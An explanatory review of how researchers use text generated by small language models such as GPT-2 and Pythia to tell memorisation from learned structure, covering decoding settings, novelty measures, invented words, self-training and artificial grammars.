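# What text generated by small language models shows about the structure they have learned

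## What a generation probe is and what it can rule out

A generation probe is an experiment in which a researcher uses the text a language model generates to infer what the model has learned. The researcher trains a small model on text from a source with known rules, or puts such text in the model's prompt, and then checks the output against the rules and the training text. The source may be an artificial grammar, a board game, a street map, a computer program or an edited collection of English. Output is valid if it obeys the source's rules and novel if it does not occur in the training text.

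A generation probe is meant to distinguish memorisation from abstraction. A model memorises when it reproduces training sequences, or pieces of them, without having learned the rule that produced them. It abstracts when it learns a regularity that also applies to cases absent from the training text. Either can produce fluent and correct output, so telling them apart depends on the design of the experiment. Most of the experiments use models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019.

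### From next-token prediction to generated text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its calculations) to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in real text. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar or facts about the world. If it learns any, it does so because they improve its predictions.

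To generate text, a program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, appends it and repeats. The method of picking tokens is called decoding. Pure sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest total probability.

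Three common adjustments lie between pure sampling and greedy decoding. Suppose that after "The tired dog" a model gives 50% to "slept", 30% to "sat", 15% to "barked", 4% to "sang" and 1% to "Tuesday". Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number t before turning them into probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5, "slept" rises to about 69% and "Tuesday" falls to 0.03%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them, so k = 2 leaves "slept" with 62.5% and "sat" with 37.5%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two words reach only 80%, so "barked" also stays in and the other two are dropped. The size of the set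 therefore changes from step to step, whereas a fixed k excludes reasonable words where many would fit and includes bad ones where only a few would.

Sampling settings depend on taste as well as theory. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a tutorial begun in 2019, Gwern gives 0.7 as the usual temperature for GPT-2 prose. But Gwern found that it caused too many repeated lines in poetry, where 0.9 to 1 worked much better.

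A generation probe's validity score depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, so a score reported without those settings is hard to interpret. If a model puts 1% of its probability on rule-breaking tokens at every step, only 37% of its 100-token outputs would be free of errors under pure sampling (0.99 to the power 100). If top-k or top-p sampling removed those tokens, every output would be valid, even though the model was the same. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical basis for this effect in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

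### GPT-2 and models of its size

OpenAI trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper, describes four sizes of the model, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. All four are transformers, which calculate each new token from the earlier tokens using a weighting mechanism called attention. The training text, WebText, came from about eight million documents behind links that Reddit users had shared and rated well.

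These models are very small by 2026 standards, and findings about them may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Researchers keep using them mainly because they can train one from scratch. They can then choose the source, keep all the training text, and check whether it contains a given output. Training is also now cheap. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of nanochat, a project for training small models, who estimates that the original GPT-2 run cost about $43,000 and took 168 hours on 32 specialised chips. The developer now beats GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 evaluations with about three hours of training, for roughly $73. At that price, a researcher can repeat an experiment with a different source or with one construction removed from the training text.

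A researcher who uses a ready-made model depends on whoever holds its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their 2023 study of copying, *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, because it had the largest training set they could access.

### Why one good passage proves little

The best-known early GPT-2 sample starts from two human-written sentences about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model's continuation reads much like a news report, with a name for the species, several quotes from an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez, and speculation about where the animals came from. The sample was an impressive demonstration that a model trained only on next-token prediction could stay on an unlikely topic for several paragraphs, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about what the model had learned.

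The first is selection. Radford and colleagues say they picked the passage from ten samples generated with k = 40. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that it chose the displayed samples by hand. It adds that getting a good sample takes a few tries, with reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics and poor ones on technical or esoteric material. Even if only one passage in ten were good, a set of ten would contain at least one good passage 65% of the time. Gwern similarly notes that a program can keep producing candidate poems, so what a person selects from them can be pretty decent.

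The quality of the unicorn sample also depended partly on the decoding method. Holtzman and colleagues gave the same prompt to the 762-million-parameter GPT-2. Beam search ended in a loop that repeated the name of a Mexican university, and pure sampling produced incoherent text about Bolivian cattle. They attribute the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together receive too much probability. Neither output would have convinced a reader that the model had mastered the structure of a news report.

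A news story about unicorns has no rules to check it against. Readers judge it by their general impression, which misses errors such as the four horns the unicorns have in the published sample.

Copying is a less likely explanation here, since few web pages can have covered the topic. Radford and colleagues checked for copying across a larger set of samples by measuring what share of eight-word runs also occurred in WebText. Most samples had less than 1% overlap, compared with a median of 2.6% for human-written articles outside the training set. This is evidence against long copied stretches, but a text could pass the check and still consist entirely of seven-word runs that are also in WebText.

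### Two conditions for evidence

McCoy and colleagues turned the concern about copying into a requirement. For generated text to be clear evidence that a model has learned some abstraction A, it has to meet two conditions:

- Quality: the text is well formed with respect to A.
- Novelty: the model did not copy the text from its training data.

If a model produces coherent text by reproducing a paragraph from its training set, the coherence is the work of the person who wrote the paragraph. Generated text therefore has to be both novel and coherent to count as evidence of what the model has learned, since random characters are novel and copied text can be perfectly grammatical. In practice there is a trade-off between the two. McCoy and colleagues found that every decoding change that made text more novel also lowered its quality, by their automatic measure.

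McCoy and colleagues count a structure in generated text as novel only if it appears in neither the training set nor the context, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. Including the context keeps an unusual phrase repeated from the prompt from counting as novel. They also separate novelty from diversity, because a model's output can be diverse even if every sentence is copied from the training set, and a model can produce the same novel sentence repeatedly. Human writing also duplicates some text, such as book titles and stock phrases, so they compare the model's output with human text from the same kind of source.

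The conditions are a good filter, but text can meet both of them without any abstraction. A model may build a new sentence entirely from phrases in its training data. The conditions also apply to only one abstraction at a time, so a new sentence with correct verb agreement does not show whether the model keeps track of who did what to whom.

### Four explanations of valid output

When a model produces valid text, at least four accounts of how it did so are available.

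The simplest explanation to rule out is copying. Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. The model reproduced the speech with greedy decoding, but with pure sampling it copied at first and typically drifted away within 100 to 200 tokens.

A model may instead recombine copied pieces. For example, a model trained on "the court rejected the appeal" and "the committee approved the budget" can produce "the committee rejected the appeal", even if that sentence was not in its training data. Whether this counts as abstraction depends on how large the pieces are and what determines how they are joined. Swapping whole clauses at full stops requires very little abstraction, but putting any noun phrase wherever a noun phrase can go is close to what linguists mean by grammar.

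A third account is surface statistics, meaning how often short runs of tokens occur and follow one another. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting. If "the tired dog" occurs 20 times in the training text and "slept" follows it in 5 of those cases, a 4-gram model gives "slept" a probability of 25%. The model uses only the last three words, but it can still write new sentences because overlapping runs link up in orders that never occurred in the training text.

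The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a rule or tracks a hidden state. A hidden state is a fact about the source that the text does not state but that determines what may come next, such as the board position after a list of chess moves. Most generation probes are designed to test this possibility, but it too covers more than one process. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a model that could form the plural "elephants" either by adding -s to "elephant" or by analogy, replacing "giraffe" with "elephant" in "giraffes", and would produce the same word both ways.

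### A worked example with 12 bits

A very small source shows how well validity and novelty can distinguish these accounts. It produces strings of 12 bits, divided into four groups of three, and a string is valid if every group has an even number of ones. Each group can therefore be 000, 011, 101 or 110, so 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 of the 4,096 possible strings are valid. The researcher trains a model on 64 of these. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that every sequence of up to three consecutive bits appears at each position in the same proportion of the 64 strings as of the full 256.

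The source is a reduced version of one that *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) uses to study when models learn a rule and when they memorise. The paper gives general formulas for the two baselines. With D bits in groups of G, a random string is valid with probability 2^(−D/G), which here is 1/16 or 6.25%. With N training strings, a generator that samples evenly from all valid strings produces a training string with probability N/(2^(G−1))^(D/G), which here is 64/256 or 25%.

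The generators in the table below differ only in what they use to choose each bit. "Duplicated" is the share of all generated strings that occur among the 64.

| Generator | Valid | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Copies whole training strings | 100% | 100% |
| Joins groups of three from training strings | 100% | 25% |
| Counts, using position and one previous bit | 6.25% | 1.6% |
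| Counts, using position and two previous bits | 100% | 25% |
| Counts, using position and all previous bits | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the even-number rule | 100% | 25% |

The copier has the same validity as the rule-follower, but its duplicate rate shows that it is copying. The 25% in the bottom row shows that even a generator that has learned the rule perfectly will reproduce training strings when the source is small. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using 36-bit strings. With groups of three and 4,096 training strings, a perfect rule-follower would duplicate a training string about 0.02% of the time, so even a duplicate rate of 1% would point to copying.

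The example also shows how easily chance can produce an impressive hand-picked sample. A random string is both valid and absent from the training set about 4.7% of the time (192 of 4,096). Someone who makes ten strings by flipping coins has a 38% chance of getting at least one such string to display.

The third bit of a group depends on the two before it together. Knowing only the second bit doesn't help. If it is 0, for example, the permitted groups are 000 and 101, so the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A counting model that uses position and one previous bit therefore guesses in every group and stays at chance. With one more bit of context, it no longer has to guess and matches the rule-follower in both columns, because its table of counts amounts to the rule written out case by case. (If the 64 strings were drawn at random, chance differences in frequency would push its duplicate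 rate somewhat above 25%.) With still longer runs of previous bits, the duplicate rate eventually reaches 100%, since a counting model that uses all the previous bits can only reproduce its training strings.

So a claim that a model goes "beyond surface statistics" is unclear unless the researcher states the run length of the baseline. On this source, a model with 100% valid output does better than statistics over runs of two bits but only as well as statistics over runs of three. Position also matters, because a model that used the two previous bits without tracking where the groups begin would produce valid strings only 24% of the time.

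More samples from the same set-up would not distinguish the rule-follower from the model that joins groups, since both spread their output evenly over the same 256 strings, but changing the training set might. The researcher could leave 110 out of the fourth group while keeping it in the other three, and see whether the model ever writes it there. A model that applies one rule to all groups would do so, unlike one that counts separately for each position. However, a model that joins groups regardless of their position would also write 110 there, and the changed training text is equally consistent with a source that forbids it in the fourth group. The concern about joined groups has some basis in practice, as Wang and colleagues attribute most of the novel valid output of their image-style models to new combinations of memorised groups.

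For English, the appropriate run length is much less obvious. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a 160-million-parameter transformer, trained on simple children's stories, with a set of counting rules. Each rule keeps some of the preceding tokens, ignores others, or lets any token stand in a given place, so that "the tired dog" can share its counts with "the brown dog". Allowing up to seven tokens of context gives 378 distinct rules. The best-fitting rule had the same top prediction as the transformer in 79% of cases, and in 68% when he repeated the exercise on Wikipedia. Because Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction, these figures overstate how well surface statistics could predict its output in advance. He presents the result as a description of the predictions, not an explanation. Even so, later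 work also found a close fit with simple measures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that its models assign to words.

These numbers show that any baseline for English has to be strong. They don't rule out learned rules, because agreement averaged over tokens can be high even when the few tokens that depend on a rule are wrong. In the 12-bit source, the counting model with one previous bit gives exactly the right probabilities at eight of the twelve positions, but fifteen out of sixteen of its strings are invalid.

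## Free text from GPT-2 compared with its training text

The most direct way to check free text for copying is to search the training data for everything the model writes. McCoy and colleagues (2023) did this with a set of analyses called RAVEN ("rating verbal novelty"). They measured how many of the phrases, sentence structures and single words in the output were novel, then judged the novel words by hand.

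They analysed all four sizes of GPT-2, and the results below are for the largest unless stated otherwise. Its training set, WebText, has 7.7 billion words. To compare designs on equal data, they also analysed three smaller models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words: a transformer, an LSTM (an older design that processes one word at a time and carries forward a running summary) and Transformer-XL, which combines attention with a running summary.

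Each model continued 1,000 prompts from its test set, which is text from the same source as its training data but kept out of training. The Wikitext models received 512 words per prompt and wrote 1,000 more, and GPT-2 received and wrote about the same amounts. The human baseline was the text that followed each prompt in the original document. McCoy and colleagues mainly used top-40 sampling, as the developers of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL had done.

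### Short and long phrases

On Wikitext-103, 6% of the two-word runs in the human text were novel, compared with 2 to 3% in the models' text. For three-word runs, the figures were 31% and 17 to 22%. The gap closed as the runs got longer. Most of the models' five-word runs were novel. Almost all of their runs longer than six words were novel, a slightly higher share than in the human text.

The models were therefore joining familiar short phrases into new sequences, so wholesale copying was not the usual source of their text. Surface statistics over runs of two or three words could still explain it.

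The shortage of novel short phrases depended on the sampling method. Top-40 sampling removes many unseen word pairs, which partly explains the low figure for two-word runs. When McCoy and colleagues switched to pure sampling, the same models produced more novel runs than the human writers at every length.

### The trade-off between novelty and quality

McCoy and colleagues compared many decoding settings using a single measure of novelty, the pointwise duplication score. A word's score is the length of the shortest run of words ending with it that does not occur in earlier text. For example, if a model writes "the tired dog sang", and both "sang" and "dog sang" occur in earlier text but "tired dog sang" does not, then "sang" scores 3. A word that has never occurred before scores 1. A word deep inside a copied passage could score in the hundreds, so they capped each score at 5 before averaging.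 A higher average means more duplication.

They calculated this score for 12 decoding settings per model. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, as a stand-in for quality. A perplexity of 90 means that the other model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely tokens. Raising k, p or the temperature increased both novelty and perplexity. GPT-2 came closest to human text with top-p sampling at p = 0.95. At that setting, its duplication score was 4.41, compared with 4.47 for human text, and its perplexity was 93.7, compared with 89.4. None of the Wikitext models matched their human baseline on both measures at any setting.

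Perplexity is a questionable measure of quality here. A model trained on similar text predicts familiar phrases more easily, so part of the trade-off may come from the measure itself. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Memorization* by having GPT-4o grade the output on story endings, lines of poetry and practical puzzles. Its grades correlated moderately with human ones (0.53 to 0.62). They then took the harmonic mean of each grade and the share of unseen n-grams, so the score is low if either number is low. For example, text with 90% unseen n-grams and a quality of 10% scores only 18%.

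They then raised the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, from 0.5 to 2. The share of unseen n-grams rose throughout, but the combined score peaked and then fell as quality collapsed. So the trade-off is not just an artefact of perplexity, at least in models somewhat larger than GPT-2. Moving from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B improved the combined score, mainly through better quality on the stories and puzzles and more unseen n-grams on the poetry.

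Some of the novelty in model text also seems to consist of mistakes. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read passages by humans and by two OLMo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and to rate individual expressions. In the models' text, the expressions with the most unusual n-grams were less likely to make sense in context. Human fiction showed no such relationship. The writers also judged about 91% of the expressions with the most novel n-grams not to be creative, but that matters less here because an uncreative new sentence can still be good evidence that a model has learned grammar.

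### Larger models and cleaner baselines

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the phrase analysis on a much larger corpus. They built an index that finds, for each generated token, the longest run ending there that also occurs in the training data. The length of this run is one less than the uncapped pointwise duplication score, except that McCoy and colleagues also searched the prompt and the model's earlier output. They tested all eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a collection of 334 billion tokens.

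Merrill and colleagues' results look like the reverse of the earlier ones. In text from the largest Pythia, 8% of two-token runs were novel, compared with 5% in human text, but 93% of ten-token runs were novel, compared with 98% in human text. The researchers suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the difference.

Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement. Merrill and colleagues' main comparison used pure sampling without a prompt, and McCoy and colleagues had also found extra novelty in short runs under pure sampling. For long runs, the choice of human baseline matters. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's validation set, the same kind of baseline as McCoy's, and found that a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Against that baseline, the model was more novel at every length, as in the earlier study. The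 model was less novel than the human text in long runs only when they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. If WebText and Wikitext-103 contain similar repetition, it may partly explain why McCoy and colleagues found models more novel than people over long stretches.

The results are still reassuring for models of GPT-2's size. The average longest match was 4.1 to 4.6 tokens for the three Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, slightly below the 4.7 of the cleaner human baseline. It rose to 5.1 at one billion parameters and 6.2 at 12 billion. McCoy and colleagues found no such trend across the four sizes of GPT-2. The largest model produced the most novel text, but the 345-million-parameter model's text was more novel than that of the 762-million-parameter model.

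A measurement from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports that 1.4% of the 13-grams in text from the smallest GPT-2 also appeared in an index of two million documents from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of WebText. The figure for held-out human text from the same collection was 2.7%. Both figures are probably too low because the index covers only part of GPT-2's training text. The human figure also includes quotations and boilerplate that web pages share.

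### Long copied passages

Low average copying can hide rare but very long copies. McCoy and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of ten-word runs were copies, yet all their models sometimes reproduced passages of 100 words or more. In several cases, GPT-2's entire output of over 1,000 words was in its training set. The small Pythia models had a lower average than the cleaner human baseline, but their longest copied runs were 187 to 207 tokens, compared with 66 in the baseline.

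Models seem to copy long passages mainly because those passages are repeated in the training data. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about individual years of The Boat Race, an annual rowing competition, and these articles share many sentences. All three Wikitext models generated the same 100-word run, which occurs 56 times in the training set. On average, the 100-word runs that models copied occurred more than ten times in training, whereas a randomly chosen 100-word run typically occurs once. In the text that Merrill and colleagues generated, many of the copied runs were software licences and standard blocks of code. One 64-token run from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

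Decoding also strongly affects this kind of copying. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of novel ten-token runs in Pythia-12B's output fell from 93% to 71%. Merrill and colleagues explain this in terms of the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. For runs longer than ten tokens, the loss was about half as large if the token completed a run from the training data, though some of these runs may simply be easier to complete. Tokens that continue a run from the training data therefore tend to be among the most probable, and decoding that excludes the least probable tokens will choose them more often. Settings that make output more coherent also make it more likely to be copied, so researchers need to check for copying under the settings they use.

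Exact matching can also miss training text that a model has paraphrased. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched for training passages similar in meaning to text generated by SmolLM and SmolLM2 models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for new human text, so a score of 1 means the generated text is as close to the training data as human writing is. When the models continued a 1,000-token prompt, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a prompt, both produced text closer to their training data, especially in short passages.

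Exact matching can count a paraphrase of a training document as novel even though the paraphrase contains no new ideas. This makes exact matching a poor test of novelty for studying content. It is still a reasonable test for studying grammar, because a model has to have learned something about English to reword a sentence correctly.

### Sentence structure

A model could still produce new phrases by putting different words into memorised sentence templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran automatic parsers on the generated text and the training data. A parse structure is the tree of phrases in a sentence with the words removed. A dependency arc is a pair of words and the grammatical relation between them, such as "dog" as the subject of "barked". A dependency role is a single word and its place in a relation, such as "dog" as a subject. The table gives the percentage of each that was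 novel.

| Text | Parse structures | Dependency arcs | Dependency roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Wikipedia | 82% | 13% | 0.53% |
| Three Wikitext models | 83–87% | 7–8% | 0.16–0.25% |
| Human, WebText | 65% | 5% | 0.18% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 3% | 0.11% |

Two thirds of GPT-2's sentences had a structure that no training sentence had, so the model probably wasn't filling in whole-sentence templates. As with phrases, its text was often novel in its larger structures but less novel than human text in its smaller ones. All the figures come from top-40 sampling, so the decoding method may again account for part of the shortfall in novel arcs and roles.

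The high figures in the parse-structure column are less impressive than they look, because a long sentence has so many parts that its complete tree will rarely match another, and a parser will assign a tree even to an ungrammatical sentence. To show that the sentences are also well formed, McCoy and colleagues rely on earlier work in which annotators marked fewer than 3% of the tokens in other model-generated text as grammatical errors, so novelty and quality were measured on different samples. The parsers also make mistakes, particularly on unusual sentences, and after checking examples by hand, McCoy and colleagues reported only four of their seven measures.

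### Invented words

The analysis of invented words is more convincing because it tests novelty and quality on the same words. GPT-2 can join tokens into words that never occur in WebText, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". McCoy and colleagues judged 96% of its new words to be well formed, compared with 99% of those in the human text. GPT-2 used 94% of its new words grammatically, compared with 97% for the human writers.

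GPT-2 chose correctly between -s and -es in 72 of 74 new plurals, and between an apostrophe and 's in 135 of 136 new possessives. When a new plural was the subject of a sentence, the verb agreed with it in 25 of 26 cases. In one correct case, 19 words, including three singular nouns, separate the invented plural "Huamangas" from its verb, "have". Counts over the last few words would not predict a plural verb there. But most short sentences are easier than this, and 26 cases is a small sample.

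GPT-2 did much worse on acronyms. It wrote 75 new ones along with their full names, and only 28% matched those names, compared with 81% (17 of 21) in human text. For instance, it shortened "Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment" to "ELIGO". GPT-2 may have had trouble picking out the initials because its tokens often contain several letters.

McCoy and colleagues' results are much better evidence that GPT-2 learned grammatical form than that it learned meaning. They judged 12% of its new words clearly or probably unsuitable for their context, compared with 0.3% of those in the human text. The surrounding sentences contained errors that break no rule of grammar, such as a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml of liquid. GPT-2 did define some of its new words sensibly, including "co-causation".

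GPT-2 was about 13 times as likely to put a word in quotation marks if the word was new, close to the tenfold difference in human text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may keep track of whether a word is new. It could also be responding to how rarely the word's pieces occur together, which would produce much the same pattern.

These results depend on a search of the training data. McCoy and colleagues checked the 92 basic irregular verbs of English and found the incorrect regular form of every one, such as "becomed", in WebText. Researchers who study children often assume that such a form must be the child's own, because adults don't say it, but the same assumption can't be made about GPT-2.

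A few of the new words help to show whether GPT-2 was applying a rule or working by analogy. The best evidence for a rule comes from stems that never occur in training. For example, GPT-2 wrote "LHAWs" after "LHAW" appeared in its context. It could not have learned from training which words were similar to "LHAW", so McCoy and colleagues think it more likely that the model simply added the plural ending. Their evidence for analogy comes from a passage whose prompt contains "torero", the Spanish word for a bullfighter. GPT-2 went on to write "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", apparently replacing the first four letters of "torero" with forms of the verb "tear". English has no rule that adds -ro to verbs. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on a handful of examples.

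*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the question more systematically by giving invented adjectives to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and examining how it turned them into nouns. It compared the results with the predictions of a rule-based model and an analogical one. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the analogical model was much more accurate where English varies, as it does between "curiosity" and "nervousness". So correct regular forms, such as GPT-2's plurals, cannot by themselves show that a model uses rules.

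### Training GPT-2 on its own output

The studies above compare a model's text with human text at a single point. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) examines what happens when small differences accumulate. Liu generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained the model on them, and repeated the process until generation 10, without adding any human text. The study tracks how often 17 features occur but doesn't check whether each instance is correct or novel, so it is direct evidence of which structures the model tends to produce, but only indirect evidence of which ones it has mastered.

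Liu claims in the paper's subtitle that "deep syntax dies" while surface markers increase. Liu assigned each feature a depth from 0 to 3, according to how many nested grammatical relations it requires, and predicted that deeper features would decline faster. The table shows the rates of 13 of the features at generation 10 as multiples of their original rates.

| Feature | Depth | Rate at generation 10 |
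|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | 0 | 2.26 |
| Regular past tense | 1 | 1.80 |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | 0 | 1.44 |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | 1.02 |
| Relative clauses | 2 | 0.72 |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | 0.48 |
| Subjunctive | 3 | 0.47 |
| Passives | 2 | 0.45 |
| Parentheses | 2 | 0.43 |
| Semicolons | 1 | 0.36 |
| Colons | 1 | 0.35 |
| Question marks | 2 | 0.08 |
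| Exclamation marks | 0 | 0.01 |

The average change falls with depth, from a 25% increase at depth 0 to a 53% decrease at depth 3. But adverbial clauses, such as "while others hesitate", held steady, though they are a clear case of one clause inside another. Relative clauses fell by 28%, so the average decline for these two kinds of subordinate clause was about 13%. That is close to the 10% average decline at depth 1, which Liu calls local syntax. Much of the 47% average decline at depth 2 comes from question marks, parentheses and irregular verbs. The depth assigned to irregular verbs is debatable, since "went" and "walked" fill the same place in a sentence.

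The number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by 33%, which is also hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Liu attributes the apparent complexity to chains of loosely connected phrases, but this measure counts only subordinate clauses. Longer sentences may account for part of the rise. Even so, Liu's example of generation-10 prose includes "some argue that", a clause beginning with "while", and the embedded question "how quickly humans can adapt".

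The evidence for the large declines in passives and the subjunctive is limited. Liu's search for passives finds only about 31% of them, because it misses irregular forms such as "was written". The subjunctive is the only feature at depth 3, and it was already rare, at roughly one instance per 4,000 tokens. All 32 prompts were declarative openings, so a drift towards essay-like prose could also have removed questions and exclamations.

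For GPT-2 alone, the correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.37, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Pooling it with four other models gave a clearer correlation of 0.54. When Liu trained GPT-2 on new human text in each generation, the correlation was close to zero, so the pattern seems to come from self-training. Results from the larger models support a relationship with depth, but they don't show deep syntax disappearing. In the largest, Pythia-2.8B, features at depth 2 fell by an average of only 3% and the subjunctive rose by 4%, while surface markers more than quadrupled.

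## Models trained on artificial grammars

Checking GPT-2's free text for grammatical errors requires a parser or a human reader, and both make mistakes. With an artificial grammar, the researcher writes the rules, so a program can decide exactly whether a generated string is valid. The grammar can also supply as many new strings as an experiment needs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023; journal version 2025) trained models with GPT-2's smallest design on strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3 generated by artificial grammars.

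### Deriving a string

A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules. Its terminal symbols appear in the finished string, and its nonterminal symbols stand for larger units, much as "noun phrase" does in English. Each rule replaces one nonterminal with a short sequence of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it, which is why the grammar is called context-free. A derivation starts from a single root symbol and ends when only terminals are left. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability.

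These are some of the rules in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, where 1, 2 and 3 are terminals and the higher numbers are nonterminals:

- 13 → 11 12
- 11 → 8 8
- 12 → 9 8
- 9 → 3 3, or 1 1, or 1 2 1
- 8 → 1 2, or 3 1 1, or 3 3 1
- 7 → 2 2 1, and others that begin with 3

Starting from 13, one derivation goes as follows:

1. 13 becomes 11 12.
2. 11 becomes 8 8 and 12 becomes 9 8, giving 8 8 9 8.
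3. The four symbols become 1 2, 3 1 1, 3 3 and 1 2, giving 1 2 3 1 1 3 3 1 2.

The full grammar has three more levels above 13, so its strings are between 64 and 729 digits long. Half of the strings from the hardest grammar have more than 247 digits.

Allen-Zhu and Li also made the grammars locally ambiguous, so that a model could not handle the strings by looking only at nearby symbols. Suppose a new group of digits begins with 3 3 1 2. If 2 1 comes next, the groups must be 3 3 1 and 2 2 1, which are an 8 and a 7. If a 3 comes next, the groups must be 3 3 and 1 2, which are a 9 and an 8. The same ambiguity recurs at every level, over longer stretches of text.

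The standard way to check such a string is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. The program records which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines neighbouring stretches. For example, if it finds that 3 3 can come from a 9 and 1 2 from an 8, it can record that 3 3 1 2 can come from a 12. The string is valid if the root can produce all of it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that checking one string this way by hand might take half an hour.

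Random guessing would almost never produce a valid string in these grammars. The hardest grammar probably has more than 10^80 valid strings, but there are over 10^140 strings of 300 or more digits. In the 12-bit example, by comparison, one random string in 16 was valid.

A grammar of real English was much easier to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted one from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-marked structure. A model with only 135,000 parameters produced valid strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Models of that size could not learn the hardest artificial grammar. The treebank strings average only 28 symbols, and neighbouring symbols often determine the structure. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase.

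This doesn't mean that 135,000 parameters are enough to learn English syntax. The terminals were word classes such as "plural noun", so the model did not have to learn any words. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, to save computing time. The remaining grammar has 65 ways to build a noun phrase and is so permissive that a string can satisfy it without matching any acceptable sentence.

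### Completion, diversity and probability

The main models had 86 million parameters and trained on 4.9 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li drew new strings throughout, so a test string had almost certainly not occurred in training. They compared the original GPT-2 design with four variants that handle word order differently. They trained each model only once per grammar, so small differences between the variants may be due to chance.

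In the first generation test, each model completed a new string from its first 50 digits. In another version, it generated a whole string without a prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li used pure sampling, so improbable errors could still appear in the output. The models often produced entirely valid strings, although the original design did not learn the two hardest grammars well.

A model could still produce valid output from a small stock of memorised strings, so the second test measured diversity using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Conversely, if a sample of M outputs contains no repeats, the model probably has at least on the order of M² possible outputs. Allen-Zhu and Li collected 20,000 valid strings per model, so M² is 4 × 10^8.

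They applied the argument to both the digits and the sequences of nonterminals behind them. A model could otherwise memorise a few sequences of 7s, 8s and 9s and still appear diverse by varying the digits under them. Going from the root to the fifth of the seven levels, they found no repeats on the hardest grammar and concluded that the model could produce at least 4 × 10^8 distinct forms.

That number is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a strict minimum. A sample of 20,000 contains about 200 million pairs. If a model chose evenly among 400 million forms, the sample would have no repeats about 61% of the time. With 67 million forms, this would still happen 5% of the time, so the test makes anything below roughly that number unlikely. This threshold is slightly less than the model's number of parameters. A separate estimate of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a string is, gives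 much stronger evidence of diversity. The estimate was 275 bits for the original design, equal to the entropy of an even choice among 2^275 strings, compared with 268 bits for the grammar.

Diverse output means the model is not just reproducing a short list of memorised strings or templates, though it could still be joining memorised pieces, as in the 12-bit example. But in this grammar the joins must also follow rules at six successive levels for the whole string to be valid.

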